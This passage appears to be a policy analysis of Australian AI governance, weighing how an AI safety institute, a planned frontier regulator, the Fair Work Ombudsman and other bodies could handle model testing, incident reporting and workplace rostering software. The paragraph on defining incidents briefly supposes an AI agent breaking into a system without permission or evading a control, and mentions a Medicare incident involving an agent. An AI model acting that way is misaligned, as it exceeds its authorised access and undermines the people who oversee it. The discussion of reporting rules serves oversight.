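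| Blocking a product | Power to issue binding orders | Strong evidence of danger | Testing and law | Developers and ministers | No AI body yet; the planned regulator's powers are undecided |

### The tasks that depend on developers

The institute is the natural place for early testing, but it has even less influence over American companies than UK AISI, which lost early access for 17 days in September. To gain bargaining power, the parliamentary committee proposed in an October letter to Albanese that companies wanting to train models in Australia should have to give security agencies early access to new models, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings. Its final report again called for conditions on companies that train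 advanced models in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

This would give Australia leverage over a company that wants Australian land and electricity for its data centres, but not over one that trains its models overseas and only sells them in Australia. The planned regulator would have a wider reach because its rules would apply to every frontier AI company operating in Australia.

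How much the rules add will depend on when models are evaluated and who evaluates them. The government has not announced whether evaluations must come before release, and an evaluation after launch would not give ministers early warning. If companies may choose a private assessor, the institute could end up reading other people's reports instead of doing the evaluations itself. If the law names the institute as the evaluator, it would gain a right of access. The regulator would keep the power to punish, so engineers could talk to the institute more freely. Either way, Washington could again ask an American company to hold a model back. Australia is also a fairly small market, and a developer that finds the rules too demanding might launch there later.

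Incident tracking should be easier to agree on. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company would support compulsory reporting. Only the developer has the logs that show what an agent did, and the Medicare case shows how long a government may wait to learn of an incident when the developer has no duty to report it. For now, the institute can collect only information that companies volunteer or journalists uncover.

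The hard part is defining an incident. The government wants to include "misaligned behavior", meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Taken literally, this covers a chatbot that writes two paragraphs when its developer wanted one, and the regulator would receive too many reports to handle. A rule limited to proven damage would leave out an agent that broke into a system and took nothing. Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever a model gets into a system without permission or evades a control, even if it causes no harm. They should also punish late reporting more heavily than the incident itself, or companies will have a reason to wait to see if anyone notices.

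Technical standards need less power, at least at first. The institute has already contributed to the international network's guidance on testing, and its staff can specify how to measure whether a safeguard works. The Office of AI can use the authority of the prime minister's department to get ministries to agree on a bill, but it has no documented technical staff. Its standards also cover electricity, water and copyright, so model testing could easily get less attention than the dispute over who pays for power lines.

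Blocking a product is the most demanding task. Charlton told his audience, "We do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification", and argued that unaligned AI should be kept out of critical infrastructure. Certification would mean approval before use, but the plan announced in November contains financial penalties, no documented approval procedure and no power to withdraw a model. A very large fine might persuade a company to withdraw a model, but it would not remove the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

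### The tasks that depend on employers

No single Australian body has all the powers and skills needed to check a rostering tool. Suppose a supermarket's software gives fewer shifts to staff who often turn down late calls, and most of those staff are parents. Someone first has to obtain several months of rosters and the settings the manager chose. A specialist then reruns the software on the same records, changing only the refused calls, to see whether those staff get more shifts. Finally, a lawyer has to decide whether the pattern breaks the law.

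The Fair Work Ombudsman enforces the Fair Work Act, so it is suited to the first and last steps, while the institute's staff are better suited to the middle one. The institute could lend a specialist, who would need the software to run, so the labour department's analysis should establish whether the ombudsman can also demand it from its supplier. At three weeks a case, one specialist would complete about 16 cases a year, enough to investigate a few widely used products but far too few to check individual employers.

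The labour department already does much of the labour-market monitoring, and its economists are the right people to do it. Its weakness is independence, because it also advises the minister whose policy the figures may support or undermine. Unions have already rejected its conclusion that AI has had little effect on jobs so far. The department could reduce this distrust by publishing its data and methods on fixed dates, so that nobody could suspect a minister of choosing when to release them.

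The forum is well placed to write workplace guidance, which needs agreement between employers and unions but no legal power. It is unsuitable for settling disputes, because the employer groups and unions on it would be judging their own members' cases. Disputes belong with the Fair Work Commission, which is a tribunal. The shop workers' union wants the Commission to have a panel of AI experts. This is sensible even for someone who rejects the rest of the union's programme, because a tribunal member can hardly judge whether a ranking was fair if only the employer's supplier understands it.

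The government's decision in July to pursue workplace safety through the forum therefore covers only part of the problem, because the forum can agree on what employers should do, but another body has to find those that fall short.

### A workplace regulator or existing law

The ACTU welcomed Albanese's regulator, arguing that the Medicare breach showed AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. It said protections for workers had to be a condition of training frontier models in Australia, and noted that the airline Qantas had announced on the same day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs while speeding up its use of AI.

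The announced regulator would not have affected the Qantas decision, because its rules are for companies that build frontier models, and Qantas only uses AI. The unions had asked the parliamentary committee for a different regulator, one that would enforce rules on AI at work.

Their best argument is that an inspector can look at everyone's rosters at once without needing a complaint. An employee who loses shifts may never get the evidence she needs for a tribunal, and she could lose her manager's goodwill by bringing a case.

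Penalties matter too, but their deterrent effect depends on inspection. Suppose an unlawful tool saves a company A$1 million and the chance of being caught is one in 20. If the company cares only about money, the fine must exceed A$20 million to deter it. If inspectors raise the chance to one in four, a fine above A$4 million is enough. Unions that want a regulator "with teeth" should therefore argue for more inspectors at least as hard as for a higher maximum fine.

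Employers would rather keep existing law than have new rules and agencies, but they have not opposed all public spending on AI safety. The Business Council of Australia had called for a safety institute before the government announced one, according to Information Age's *bravo australia to establish ai safety institute*. Charlton, though a Labor minister, made much the same case as employers, arguing that applying existing laws through existing agencies gives Australia "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan, likewise favours targeted new laws only where they are needed.

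A separate workplace AI agency would overlap with existing regulators, which is a good argument against creating one. A worker who objects to a rostering program could have a complaint about discrimination, safety or privacy, and a new agency would be one more office that might send her to another. Employers would face two sets of inspectors asking about the same software. The burden would be greatest for small firms, and the committee found that many of them already don't use AI because they lack money and capacity.

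The argument is much weaker as a reason to leave the law unchanged. The labour department has not yet published its analysis of whether workplace laws are adequate for AI. Until it does, employers who say existing law is adequate and unions who say it isn't are both claiming more than the evidence supports.

The committee took a middle position. After hearing that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them, it recommended that the government encourage employers to consult them earlier. Unwilling employers could ignore this encouragement as easily as a voluntary guide. A survey by ADP, which sells payroll software, found that 44% of Australian workers use AI several times a week, but only 13% expect it to improve their job responsibilities in the coming year.

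The unions have the better case on whether workplace software should be inspected, and the employers on who should inspect it. The Fair Work Ombudsman could do most of what the unions want from a new regulator if parliament gave it a clear right to examine the software and the money to hire people who understand it. Employers would then deal with an agency they know, and the institute could keep its few specialists working on frontier models. Parliament expects the bill on AI standards in early 2027, and the labour department would need to publish its analysis before then for members to consider the two together.
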